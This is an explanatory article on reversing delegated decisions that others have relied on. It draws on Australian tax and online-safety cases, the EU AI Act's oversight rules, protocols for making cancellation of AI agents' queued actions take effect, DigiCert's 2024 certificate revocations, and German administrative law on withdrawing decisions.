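# Reversing a delegated decision after others have relied on it

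## What is a retroactive override, and why is it difficult?

In a retroactive override, a human reverses an agent's decision after it has taken effect. The agent may be an official with delegated power, a hospital's ordering software, or an AI system that books and pays on someone's behalf. Organisations delegate because nobody can check everything, and they keep the power to reverse decisions because delegates make mistakes. Reversal is difficult because other people and machines have, in the meantime, acted as though the decision would stand. These are relying parties, and their reliance is whatever they have spent, promised, given up or decided because of the decision. Administrative law, clinical medicine and distributed computing have each developed their own ways of handling reliance.

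### A letter from the tax office

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Federal Court of Australia case, shows most of the difficulty. On 10 November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich, who had not filed four years of returns on time, a statement of account for A$1,156,787.72. About A$821,000 was tax, and about A$335,000 was interest on late tax. His accountant asked the office to remit (waive) all the interest. An officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, took the file and spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing so he could take it to the bank.

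Celantano keyed some information into a template that generated the letter, and he did not read the letter before it went out on 8 December. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. The sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, the bank lent him the money, and he paid on the due date.

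On 23 February his accountant asked for an update. Celantano replied that the request about interest was still under review. Within minutes the accountant wrote back that the bank had lent only because of the letter and that his client could borrow no more. In May 2015 the office refused the request, apart from some recent interest that it waived because of its own delay, and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. By then the debt was A$361,222.47. After a further application, he received a partial remission in May 2016.

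Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive interest in December 2014 and could not use it again to reach a different answer. Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington JJ, rejected this on 25 May 2018. They agreed with him that, on the letter's natural meaning, the office had agreed to take the lump sum in full discharge of tax and interest. But they held that a decision to waive interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the power to waive so much. The office had therefore made no decision and had not used its power. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

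Kerr J dissented and would have bound the office to the letter it had sent. He reasoned that an authorised officer dealing with the request had issued what looked from the outside like a decision. He compared the officer to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. He also thought the majority's view of how decisions are made was becoming outdated, because agencies already used software to decide cases in bulk, with humans involved only on review. The majority expected such mix-ups to be rare, but Kerr J doubted it. His doubt looks well founded, since the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions that authorise automated decisions.

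The ruling settled whether the office had exercised a statutory power, but it did not undo the loan. The borrower and the bank had acted on a letter over a Deputy Commissioner's signature block, while the majority's test depends on what Celantano was thinking, which neither of them could see. Kerr J raised the bank's position, which nobody had mentioned in argument, and observed that the outcome might put the tax office's interests above those of a third party.

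The parties had also left the court only two possible answers. Both accepted that if the letter was a decision, the office could not revisit it, and the office chose not to argue that the letter was a flawed decision which it could lawfully disregard and remake. The judges themselves raised contract and estoppel (the rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has acted on), and Pintarich then tried to add both. The court refused because the office might have run its case differently at trial. An estoppel claim would have required evidence of what the office had represented, how far Pintarich relied on it, and what he stood to lose. On reliance, the office could fairly have pointed to its statements of account of 11 December, 7 January and 14 January, which all showed interest still accruing and all came before he paid. Whether they should have warned him,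 given the letter he held, is a real question, but a finding of "no decision" means that no court has to answer it.

### What has changed in Australia

*Pintarich* still stands, but it has less authority. In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator had sent the platform X a "complaint alert" about a post by Celine Baumgarten, and X withheld the post in Australia. The regulator argued that the alert was an informal request, so there was no decision for a tribunal to review. The tribunal judged the alert by its objective features and treated it as a removal notice, regardless of what the officer had intended. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the regulator's appeal on 18 February 2026.

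Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, suggests that agencies may now find it harder to escape review by arguing that no human mind was behind an automated output. Boughey adds that Pintarich might well have lost anyway, since it may not have been reasonable to read the letter he received as a ruling on the interest. But all three appeal judges took this to be the natural reading. The law firm Moray & Agnew, in *Actions speak louder than intent*, notes that only one judge in *Baumgarten* dealt with *Pintarich* in substance, and that he distinguished it.

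The gain for relying parties is smaller than it looks. Unlike Pintarich, who wanted an official act upheld, Baumgarten wanted one undone. A tribunal that treats an output as a decision can review it and set it aside, as the tribunal did with the regulator's alert, but this doesn't help a bank that has already lent.

Legislation deals more directly with decisions that no human mind has made. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, calls for express statutory authority before a computer makes an administrative decision. Laws that give this authority typically treat a named office-holder as having made the decision. Such a law would not obviously have covered Celantano's letter, since nobody meant the template to decide anything. The guidance also covers laws that let a human substitute a new decision for the computer's,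 but the questions it raises about substitution concern rights of review, not the people who acted on the first decision.

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill for one, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, on 7 September 2026. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill and is still consulting on its own framework.

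### Veto, stop and reversal

People use the word "override" for three interventions that differ greatly in how much disruption they cause. A veto comes before the decision takes effect. If Celantano had read his letter before it went out, he could have struck a sentence without anyone outside the office knowing. EU law has a formal veto in the AI Act, its main statute on artificial intelligence, which lets the European Commission write certain detailed rules, known as delegated acts. Under the Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules enter into force only if neither Parliament nor Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more.

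A retroactive override reverses a decision after it has taken effect. It differs from a stop, which interrupts an agent that is still carrying the decision out. If a system is halfway through mailing ten thousand faulty letters, stopping it prevents the remaining letters from going out but does nothing for the people whose letters have already been sent.

Whether an override is retroactive depends on the person affected, because a single decision reaches different people at different times. If the office had telephoned Pintarich on 9 December 2014 to correct the letter, he would probably have been only irritated. If it had called after the bank had lent him the money, he would already have been in debt. The office did not call the letter an error until 18 August 2015, more than six months after he had paid.

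A principal can withdraw an agent's authority without reversing what the agent decided, and vice versa. Under the same EU amendments, Parliament or Council may revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time, with effect from the day after publication or a later stated date, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. By contrast, the Australian tax office disowned the letter but left Celantano on the file, where he wrote the memorandum that recommended refusing most of the request.

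Revoking an AI agent's credentials should prevent its next purchase, but orders it has already placed stand until someone cancels them. This difference is easy to miss because switching the agent off feels like a complete remedy. Even an order placed after the revocation may bind the principal if the seller reasonably believed that the agent still had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

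### Dates, and what a reversal can put back

A reversal has retrospective effect when everyone must afterwards treat the decision as if it had never been made. It has prospective effect when the decision stops applying from the reversal onward but its past effects stand. For a continuing benefit such as a licence or a pension, a retrospective reversal means the holder was never entitled to it, while a prospective one ends the entitlement from that point.

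The difference between retrospective and prospective reversal is sharper when a decision concerns a single event. If the December letter had been a valid waiver, a retrospective reversal would have left Pintarich owing all the interest, while a prospective one would have left him owing almost nothing. The waiver would already have taken effect when he paid on 30 January. Legal systems commonly restrict the withdrawal of favourable decisions for this reason. The finding of "no decision" gave the office the same result as a full retrospective reversal, without requiring it to justify a withdrawal.

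Backdating a reversal does not in itself return money or lost time, so what can be undone depends on the kind of effect the decision has had. A reversal can undo some effects. For example, the tax office could restore its own ledger, and X could make Baumgarten's post visible again, which it did two months after she applied for review.

Other effects cannot be undone, and someone can only offset them with a new action, called a compensating action. The usual example is a refund, a second transfer that balances the original charge. If the office had refunded the A$839,115.43, Pintarich could have repaid the bank, though the loan would already have cost him interest.

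Other effects cannot be restored or offset. Baumgarten's post was put back, but Australians had been unable to read it for weeks while the argument was going on. Pintarich had told Celantano that he, Pintarich, might have to declare himself bankrupt. If he had known in early 2015 that the interest was still unsettled, he might have negotiated or sold assets on terms that were no longer available by August. An office can pay compensation, meaning money for harm that the reversal caused, but the payment does not undo the loss.

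### Correction against stability

The case for a strong power of reversal rests on accuracy and human control. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says automated systems risk making a large number of inaccurate decisions in a short period. If each output became final on release, a bad template could bind an agency to thousands of decisions before any official had seen it. Reversal can also help the person who received the decision. Robodebt, an Australian automated debt recovery scheme, wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, and for them a late correction was far better than none.

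Stability matters because people have to act on decisions, usually without any means of checking how the decider reached them. They borrow, hire, move house or turn down other offers. If any official letter could be withdrawn later, a prudent bank would wait or ask for a second confirmation, and checking would use up much of the time that delegation had saved. Huggins recounts that the Australian senator Eric Abetz asked the tax office how it would assure taxpayers that they could rely on its correspondence. Its Second Commissioner, Neil Olesen, said that it would take steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

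Reliance can also weaken control even when the overseer still has the legal power to reverse a decision. The more others have relied on the decision, the more harm correcting it does, and the more tempted a conscientious overseer is to let a known error stand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

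The article contains no rule about parties who have already acted on the output. It does not specify the date from which a reversal takes effect, what happens to later decisions that used the output, who must tell the recipients, or who pays. Under its wording, a provider could probably comply by providing a control that changes a record from "approved" to "refused" but leaves the resulting loan or job offer unchanged.

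Article 14 also does not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for high-risk obligations. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. High-risk systems on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

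## How is a revoked decision stopped from producing new effects?

A stop button of the kind Article 14 requires acts on the system that made the decision. By the time a human presses it, other systems may be producing effects by following instructions that the agent gave them earlier. An organisation has to stop these systems from acting on those instructions before it can finish undoing the effects, though it can start undoing them sooner if the harm is urgent. An office that refunds wrong charges while the billing job is still running doesn't know how many refunds it owes, and a delayed retry may charge a customer whom it has just refunded.

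### One purchase after the stop

Suppose a company's purchasing agent chooses a new supplier of laboratory freezers, and a manager reverses the choice that afternoon. The agent has already queued an instruction for the payment service to send a deposit. It has given a second agent a credential to arrange freight and reserved twenty freezers, which the supplier will treat as sold at midnight. It has also scheduled a weekly job that orders spare parts.

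A task can still cause new effects after the manager presses stop and receives three accurate confirmations: the server running the task has acknowledged the cancellation, the agent's process has exited, and the identity service has revoked the agent's token, the digital pass it presented with each request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows this with a similar case involving a queued message and a reservation.

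The deposit message is waiting for a worker at the payment service to collect it. The acknowledgement means only that the server received the cancellation and perhaps tried to act on it. Ending the agent's process doesn't remove the message, because durable queues are designed to keep messages after the sender exits. Revoking the token helps only if the worker checks it again before paying. If the queue checked the token when the message arrived and the worker pays under its own credentials, the deposit still goes out. Hearing nothing back doesn't show that the deposit was stopped. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a failed acknowledgement can leave a delivery uncertain, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome nobody knows.

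The freight agent has its own credential, which may remain in force after the first agent's token is revoked, and services that cached an earlier approval may keep accepting it. Shutting down the first agent doesn't stop the freight agent either. The cancellation reaches the freight agent only if somebody forwards it, and the freight agent may have been offline all afternoon. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe a descendant that presents a cached grant after its ancestor has lost its authority, and they conclude that the check belongs at the point where an effect would become final. Shutting down every downstream agent would be too blunt, since the freight agent may also be working for another department on separate authority.

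If the supplier checked the buyer's authority only when it set the freezers aside, revoking the token after that does not stop the sale. Cancelling the agent's task doesn't cancel the reservation unless the server passes the request on. The effect of the process exit depends on the supplier's default. If unconfirmed reservations lapse, the sale fails because the agent can no longer confirm it. Here they become sales at midnight, and the only process that had a record of the reservation and could have released it is no longer running.

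The spare-parts job is the easiest to miss because it won't run until next Monday. A search for live processes won't find it, and cancelling the finished purchasing task may not remove the schedule. If the scheduler uses the agent's own token, Monday's order will fail, but if it uses a general service account, the order will go out after people have stopped looking.

### Cancellation in agent protocols

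The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to each other. Both treat cancellation as a request. Under MCP's *Tasks* extension for long-running work, a server must acknowledge a valid cancellation but need not stop the work. The task may remain "working" after the acknowledgement and may still end as "completed". The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the request, but it then loses the easiest way to find out what happened.

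A2A offers no firmer guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for an A2A client library, describes cancellation as an attempt that may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support cancellation. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A cancel call, developers should expect no more task updates if the agent supports cancellation. The task's effects can continue after the updates end.

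These promises are weak for good reason, because a server that has already sent a payment order to a bank cannot guarantee to stop it. Zhu and Wang defend cooperative cancellation for this reason. The problem arises when an operator takes the acknowledgement as proof that no more effects will follow. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found effects that occurred after a reported cancellation or timeout.

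### How Zhu and Wang's protocol works

Zhu and Wang want an operator to be able to establish what they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The "root" is the original grant of authority, here the company's permission to the purchasing agent. Quiescence means that this grant can no longer cause new effects anywhere the protocol covers, and that every relevant effect accepted before the stop took hold is recorded. Unrelated work continues, so the payment service can keep paying other suppliers.

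The protocol starts with a ledger, a durable record of grants, each with a version number called an epoch. To revoke a grant at epoch 7, the controller retires that epoch and advances the number to 8 in a single write. From then on, the issuer does not create, delegate, reactivate or enlarge any authority under epoch 7. The same write freezes two lists, one of the places where the task could have effects and one of the messages already sent under the old authority. Authority already issued still works at this point, so the freight agent can still book a lorry.

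Next, the controller identifies the work that depends on epoch 7. Some of it may have another sufficient source of authority. If either the purchasing grant or a separate grant from the logistics department is enough to authorize the freight booking, the protocol can move the booking to the logistics grant in one recorded step, with authority for that booking only. If the booking needs both grants, it cannot continue under the logistics grant alone.

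Each place that accepts effects then installs a fence. In the example, these places are the payment service, the freight company, the supplier and the parts seller. Once its fence is up, each place rejects any request that rests on epoch 7 during the last check before the effect becomes final. This is compatible with Zhou and Zhang's conclusion, from their survey of agent access control, that checking only the call that started the work cannot deal with delegated agents and delayed operations.

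Fences go up at different times, so the protocol allows for requests that get through after the ledger entry but before the local fence. Every effect a place accepts under the old authority must come before the fence in that place's own log. Once the fence is up, the place issues a receipt for each such effect that was still outstanding at the revocation or that arrived between the ledger entry and the fence. Each place compares only entries in its own log, so the companies don't have to synchronise their clocks.

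Checking that queues are empty can miss messages in transit. One service may find its outgoing queue empty just before it sends a message, and another may find its incoming queue empty just before that message arrives. The protocol gives every message a unique identifier and compares three sets: *T*, the frozen list of messages sent under the old authority; *S*, the messages that the senders report; and *E*, the messages whose fate the recipients report. It requires *S* = *T* = *E*. A message's fate is settled when the recipient accepts it, a fence rejects it, or an enforced deadline expires. An accepted message becomes work that the recipient must account for. Matching identifiers is safer than matching totals, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out in a total.

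Finally, a verifier reports one of three outcomes. "Quiescent" requires complete and consistent evidence from every place on the list. If the evidence shows live work, an unfinished message or an effect accepted after a fence, the outcome is "not quiescent", even if other evidence is missing. If it shows none of these but is incomplete or contradictory, the outcome is "indeterminate". Neither a timeout nor the agent's own assurance can change a result to "quiescent".

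In practice, "indeterminate" may be a common answer. If the freezer supplier offers no way to query a reservation, fence it or rely on its expiry, a dead reservation looks the same from outside as one that will become a sale at midnight. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer limited to that outside evidence can reliably tell the two apart. The answer still gives the manager a reason to telephone the supplier before midnight.

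### Test results and limits

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all matched their registered expected outcomes. Seven tested whether a late effect could get through. In the basic setup, a separate worker process scheduled an effect before the controller intervened, then acknowledged a cancellation and presented the effect anyway.

| What the controller had done | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
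| Sent a cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Retired the authority, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, against a process with an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | Rejected |

In the most informative run, which had no fence, the revocation was properly recorded but the effect still went through. Two other cases left out necessary evidence, and the verifier returned "indeterminate" both times. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered and then re-hashed to look internally consistent.

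The tests involved no real bank, supplier or agent protocol, and the effects were inert entries in a local ledger. They are good evidence that the fence is what blocks a late effect, but they don't show whether payment firms and booking sites would install one. The safety proof assumes that the list of places is complete, so it doesn't cover an unlisted route or a seller who never checks and hasn't heard of the revocation.

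Even a "quiescent" result does not reverse effects that have already occurred. If the payment service accepted the deposit a second before its fence took effect, it issues a receipt and the deposit stays paid. Getting the money back takes a compensating action, which needs new authority because the old authority was revoked. An organisation that locks an agent out completely must therefore give someone else the power to make refunds.

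### Letting authority expire

Revocation works only if the news reaches every place that might honour the old authority. Expiry avoids this dependence by putting an end time in the authority itself, which each place can check without asking anyone. For example, an agent might hold a token that lasts fifteen minutes and that a controller has to keep renewing. If a renewal gets lost, the authority ends, whereas a lost revocation notice leaves it in force. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that a route has closed, provided the clock is trustworthy and the expiry covers any work derived from the original authority.

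Web certificates use both methods on a large scale. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. A company called a certificate authority decides whether to issue one. Browsers rely on the certificate to recognise the real site, and the site's owner relies on it because browsers warn visitors away from sites without a valid one. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules.

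### DigiCert's missing underscore

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had been checking some customers' control of their domains incorrectly. In one variant of a checking method, the customer published a random code in the domain's public address records, and the code had to start with an underscore so that it could never match a real subdomain. According to DigiCert (2024), a redesign that began in August 2019 left one path through its systems that neither added the underscore nor checked for it.

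The codes had at least 150 bits of randomness, so an accidental match was practically impossible. The Forum's rules still required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours, with an exception only for short-lived ones. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* reports a total of 83,267 certificates and 6,807 subscribers.

*DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's public report on the delay that followed, gives the timeline in UTC. DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 on 29 July. The next day Alegeus Technologies, a provider of employee-benefits portals (heise, *DigiCert*), sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract. By 19:01 that day, less than 21 hours after the notices, the court had granted a temporary restraining order. The order barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates it had issued to Alegeus (*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent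 Certificate Revocation*, 2024).

CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from a Tokyo meeting, summarises the arguments. Alegeus said revocation would block access to healthcare accounts and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits. It blamed DigiCert for the error and thought a seven-day delay would do little harm. The counterarguments in the slides are that the Forum's rules make customers accept immediate revocation where the rules require it, and that the court had not received all the contract documents.

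Fifty-one minutes after the order, DigiCert postponed the deadline for everyone. The order was only part of the reason. DigiCert had already spent hours discussing critical infrastructure with customers and with the teams that decide which certificate authorities browsers trust. It then tried to separate exceptional cases from ordinary ones, but gave up on 1 August because so many customers claimed to be exceptional. It revoked all 83,267 certificates on 3 August, after five days instead of one. On its status page, DigiCert (2024) warned that the services browsers use to check for revocation could take up to four more hours to show the change.

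DigiCert was also under pressure to revoke quickly. About a month earlier, Google Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting another certificate authority, Entrust, after compliance failures that included slow revocations. Chrome's team told DigiCert that the team could not grant exceptions but was not demanding a particular course of action. The team later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties.

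One commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert could have avoided the problem by revoking the certificates before telling anyone. That would probably have kept the dispute from delaying the revocation, but it would also have cut people off from services without warning, over a flaw that had almost no chance of harming them. The strict deadline still has some merit, because certificate authorities allowed to decide which of their own errors were harmless would have a reason to call most of them harmless.

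### What short lifetimes buy, and what they cost

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to rely more on expiry. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in stages. Twenty-five certificate authorities and other issuers voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. The ballot took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025). According to The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029*, the maximum falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

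The Alegeus case at most partly explains the ballot, since the Forum had been shortening certificate lifetimes ever since its first rules allowed 60 months. According to the ballot, revocation needs several parties to act in time: the issuer must revoke the certificate, a status service must publish the revocation, and the browser must learn of it. A browser can enforce an end date on its own, which the ballot describes as "incredibly reliable".

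If people discover errors at random points in a certificate's life, the average faulty certificate has half its life left. That is 199 days under the old limit and 23.5 under the new one. At DigiCert, an unrelated software change restored the underscore on 11 June 2024, 48 days before the notices went out. Under a 47-day limit, every certificate issued up to that day would have expired by 28 July. The notices would have concerned only certificates issued after 11 June that relied on an earlier check, and the ballot eventually limits the reuse of such checks to 10 days.

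For nearly five years before that change, though, shorter lifetimes would have helped much less, because each renewal could have gone through the same faulty process. Expiry limits how long one wrong decision lasts, but renewal repeats the decision if the process that made it is still broken.

The SSL Store estimates that a certificate will need about eight renewals a year if it lasts 47 days, compared with about one if it lasts 398. For the number of certificates DigiCert had to revoke, that means roughly 650,000 renewals a year instead of 76,000. Software can handle this easily, but where people renew certificates by hand, a missed date takes down a site that had nothing wrong with it. Rowley's report lists the lack of automation as a cause of the delay in 2024, and the Forum considers the pressure to automate a side benefit of the ballot. Unlike revocation, which affects only the holders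 of faulty certificates, frequent renewal burdens every certificate holder.

Short lifetimes also make everyone more dependent on the issuer. An agent with a fifteen-minute token will stop working during a twenty-minute outage at its controller, even if nobody wanted to stop it. Longer lifetimes reduce this risk but give a wrong decision more time to do damage. A forty-seven-day lifetime is still far too long to replace revocation. When the Forum introduced the category of certificates exempt from the 24-hour rule, it covered only those lasting up to ten days, with a later reduction to seven.

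An expired token doesn't necessarily stop work that another system accepted while the token was valid. The purchasing agent's deposit message could wait in a queue until after the token expires and still go through, unless the payment service checks the expiry date again when it pays.

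## When may an authority take back a decision that people have relied on?

Stopping a decision from having new effects leaves its past effects in place. Someone may have spent most of a grant before learning that it was awarded by mistake. The law must then determine whether the office may take the award back, from what date, and who bears the cost. Sections 48 to 50 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, 1976, published in German by Gesetze im Internet) cover these questions in unusual detail.

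### How Germany came to protect reliance

German courts once allowed an authority to take back any unlawful decision, even if the recipient had acted on it. Rennert (2016), in *The Protection of Legitimate Expectations under German Administrative Law*, traces the end of this rule to a large number of lawsuits in the 1950s over war losses, refugees, and civil servants' pay and pensions. Many claimants lived on benefits that officials had wrongly granted during or just after the war. The turning point was a 1956 case about a civil servant's widow whose pension an authority had reduced. In October 1957 the Federal Administrative Court held that authorities must weigh the public interest in applying the law correctly against the interest of a citizen who had trusted an official decision.

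Parliament wrote this case law into the 1976 Act with few changes, and the German states have largely identical statutes. The Act doesn't cover tax or social security proceedings, which have their own codes. Its rules on reversal are stable. The *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung verwaltungsverfahrensrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) and the *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) amended other parts of the Act, mainly on electronic communication. An amendment in between accompanied a postal reform, according to a draft law from Baden-Württemberg (2024). An older English translation, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (2004), is therefore still a fair guide, except that it ties interest to a central bank rate that no longer applies.

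The rules concern "administrative acts", meaning official decisions that settle an individual case under public law. Such a decision takes effect when the person affected receives notice of it, and its content is what the notice states. A German court would therefore start from the letter Pintarich received, not from the official's state of mind. Software may issue an administrative act without human involvement if legislation allows it and the decision requires no discretion or judgement.

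An unlawful administrative act remains in effect until somebody sets it aside, unless its error is both especially serious and obvious. Such an error makes the act void, so it never has any effect. An authority may correct obvious slips, such as typing or arithmetic errors, at any time. Most mistakes fall between these two kinds. A model answer for law students published by Mohr Siebeck (2026) describes sections 48 and 49 as exceptions to the rule that administrative acts become final even when they are unlawful.

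### Taking back an unlawful decision

Section 48 covers decisions that were unlawful from the start, and German lawyers call their reversal "withdrawal". If the decision imposed a burden, such as a fee that nobody owed, the authority may withdraw it in whole or in part, with retrospective or prospective effect. There is no reliance to protect, because the person it burdened will usually welcome the withdrawal. Because the section uses the word "may", the authority generally has discretion to leave an unlawful burden in place once the time for an appeal has passed. Section 51 requires it to look at the case again in some circumstances, for example if the person produces new evidence that would have led to a better result for them and applies within three months of learning of it.

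Decisions that grant benefits are harder to withdraw. If the benefit is money, or goods or services that can be divided, the authority may not withdraw the decision to the extent that the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. Reliance generally deserves protection if recipients have used up the benefit or made financial arrangements they cannot undo without unreasonable loss.

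Suppose a town gives a youth club €12,000 for a summer sports programme under a scheme that covers only clubs in another district. The club described itself accurately, but the official misread the map. By the time a colleague notices the mistake, the club has spent €9,000 on coaches and hall hire and has €3,000 left.

The words "so far as" let the town divide the grant. The club would normally keep the €9,000, since it spent the money in good faith and cannot get it back from the coaches. The town could withdraw the other €3,000, but the club would have to repay it only if the withdrawal were retrospective. If the club had already committed that €3,000 under a contract it could not reasonably cancel, it would probably keep that too.

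How the recipient spent the money also matters. German lawyers usually don't treat money as used up if it paid off an old debt or bought something that keeps its value, because the recipient is still better off. A club that had used the €9,000 to pay off a bank loan would have a weaker case than one that had spent it on coaches.

### Who loses the protection

Recipients cannot invoke their reliance on a decision if they obtained it by deceit, threats or bribery, or by giving information that was incorrect or incomplete in an important respect. The same applies if they knew that the decision was unlawful, or were unaware of this through gross negligence. In these cases the authority normally withdraws the decision retroactively.

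The rule on incorrect information applies even when nobody is at fault. If the club's treasurer had, by honest mistake, copied an old address into the form that placed the club in the eligible district, the club could not rely on section 48 to keep the €9,000, and the town would normally withdraw the whole grant. This puts the risk of a mistake on whoever supplied the wrong fact, which seems reasonable when the authority cannot easily check it.

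The club could still contest repayment. Section 49a, which governs repayment, applies the civil law rules on unjust enrichment, under which a recipient who no longer has the benefit may not have to return its value. The recipient loses this defence if it knew of the circumstances that led to the withdrawal, or missed them through gross negligence. On this wording, the club might avoid repaying the €9,000 if its treasurer had been honest, but it could not use this defence if the treasurer had lied about the address.

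### The one-year limit

An authority that learns of facts justifying withdrawal has one year to withdraw the decision, unless the decision was obtained by deceit, threats or bribery. The deadline still protects applicants who honestly gave wrong information, even though they cannot invoke their reliance on the decision.

How much the deadline protects recipients depends on when the year starts. In December 1984, the Grand Senate of the Federal Administrative Court, which settles disagreements between the court's panels, interpreted the rule in a way that favours authorities. It treated the year as time for making a decision, not for investigating. The year therefore begins only when the authority knows that its decision was unlawful and knows everything else it needs to decide on withdrawal, including the facts about the recipient's reliance. The official responsible for the withdrawal must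 have this knowledge, so it is not enough for the information to be in the authority's files. The limit also covers errors of law, although the section refers only to "facts". Since the authority will often need to hear the recipient before it has all the information it needs, the year may not begin until after the hearing.

Suppose the town paid the club in March 2023, an auditor found the mistake in June 2026, and the responsible official knew all the relevant facts by September 2026. The town could then withdraw the unprotected part of the grant until September 2027, four and a half years after paying it. But the club would probably have spent the last €3,000 long before then, in which case the town could recover little or nothing. Delay protects the club mainly by giving it time to spend the money, and much less through the statutory deadline.

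If the official instead did nothing with the complete file until October 2027, the club would keep the €3,000 even if it had spent none of the money.

The obvious objection to the 1984 ruling is that the deadline never starts to run for an authority that never audits its grants. France avoids this problem by counting from the original decision, and accepts the risk that a mistake may become permanent before anyone has a realistic chance of finding it.

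### Permits, and the cap on compensation

Section 48 works differently for benefits such as permits. Reliance does not in itself prevent withdrawal, but if the holder asks, the authority must compensate them for financial loss caused by relying on the decision, to the extent that the reliance deserves protection. A holder who obtained the permit by deceit or incorrect information gets no compensation.

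Suppose an official mistakenly permits a café terrace on a strip that fire engines need, and the owner spends €20,000 building it. The town may withdraw the permit, but it must then compensate the owner. The Act caps the compensation at what the permit would have been worth to the owner had it continued. If the terrace would have earned only €15,000 over the life of the permit, the town pays at most €15,000. Without the cap, the owner could gain more from the reversal than from a valid permit. The town sets the amount, and the owner has one year to claim after the town tells the owner about the right to compensation.

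Rennert sees a tendency to let the individual prevail where the matter concerns "just money", and the public interest prevail for permits and concessions. A plausible reason is that a mistaken grant costs the treasury a fixed sum, whereas a permit that blocks a fire lane endangers people for as long as it lasts. According to Rennert, an authority can cite the state's finances to resist paying compensation only if the effect on the budget would be severe enough to justify asking the citizen for a special sacrifice.

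### Lawful decisions that no longer suit

Section 49 deals with decisions that were lawful when the authority made them. The authority has made no mistake, so it has less reason to go back on its word, and the rules are tighter. It may revoke a lawful burden for the future unless it would have to impose the same burden again. It may revoke a lawful benefit, normally also only for the future, on one of five grounds:

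- legislation allows revocation, or the authority reserved the right to revoke in the decision itself;
- the holder has not met an obligation attached to the decision;
- the facts have since changed so that the authority could now refuse the benefit, and keeping it would endanger the public interest;
- the law has changed with the same result, but only so far as the holder has not yet used the benefit;
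- revocation is needed to prevent or remove serious harm to the common good.

The authority must compensate the holder for reliance if it revokes on any of the last three grounds, but not on the first two. This fits the idea of deserved reliance, because a holder who accepted a reserved right of revocation had a warning, and one who ignored an obligation could have avoided revocation by meeting it. The fourth ground reflects an older rule. Rennert recounts that even before the war, German law did not let an authority revoke a building permit at its discretion once the holder had put up the building. The one-year limit applies to all five grounds.

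Money given for a particular purpose is an exception. If the grant had been lawful but the club had spent €3,000 of it on a minibus, the town could revoke that part retrospectively and reclaim it. An authority can do the same if a recipient does not use the money promptly.

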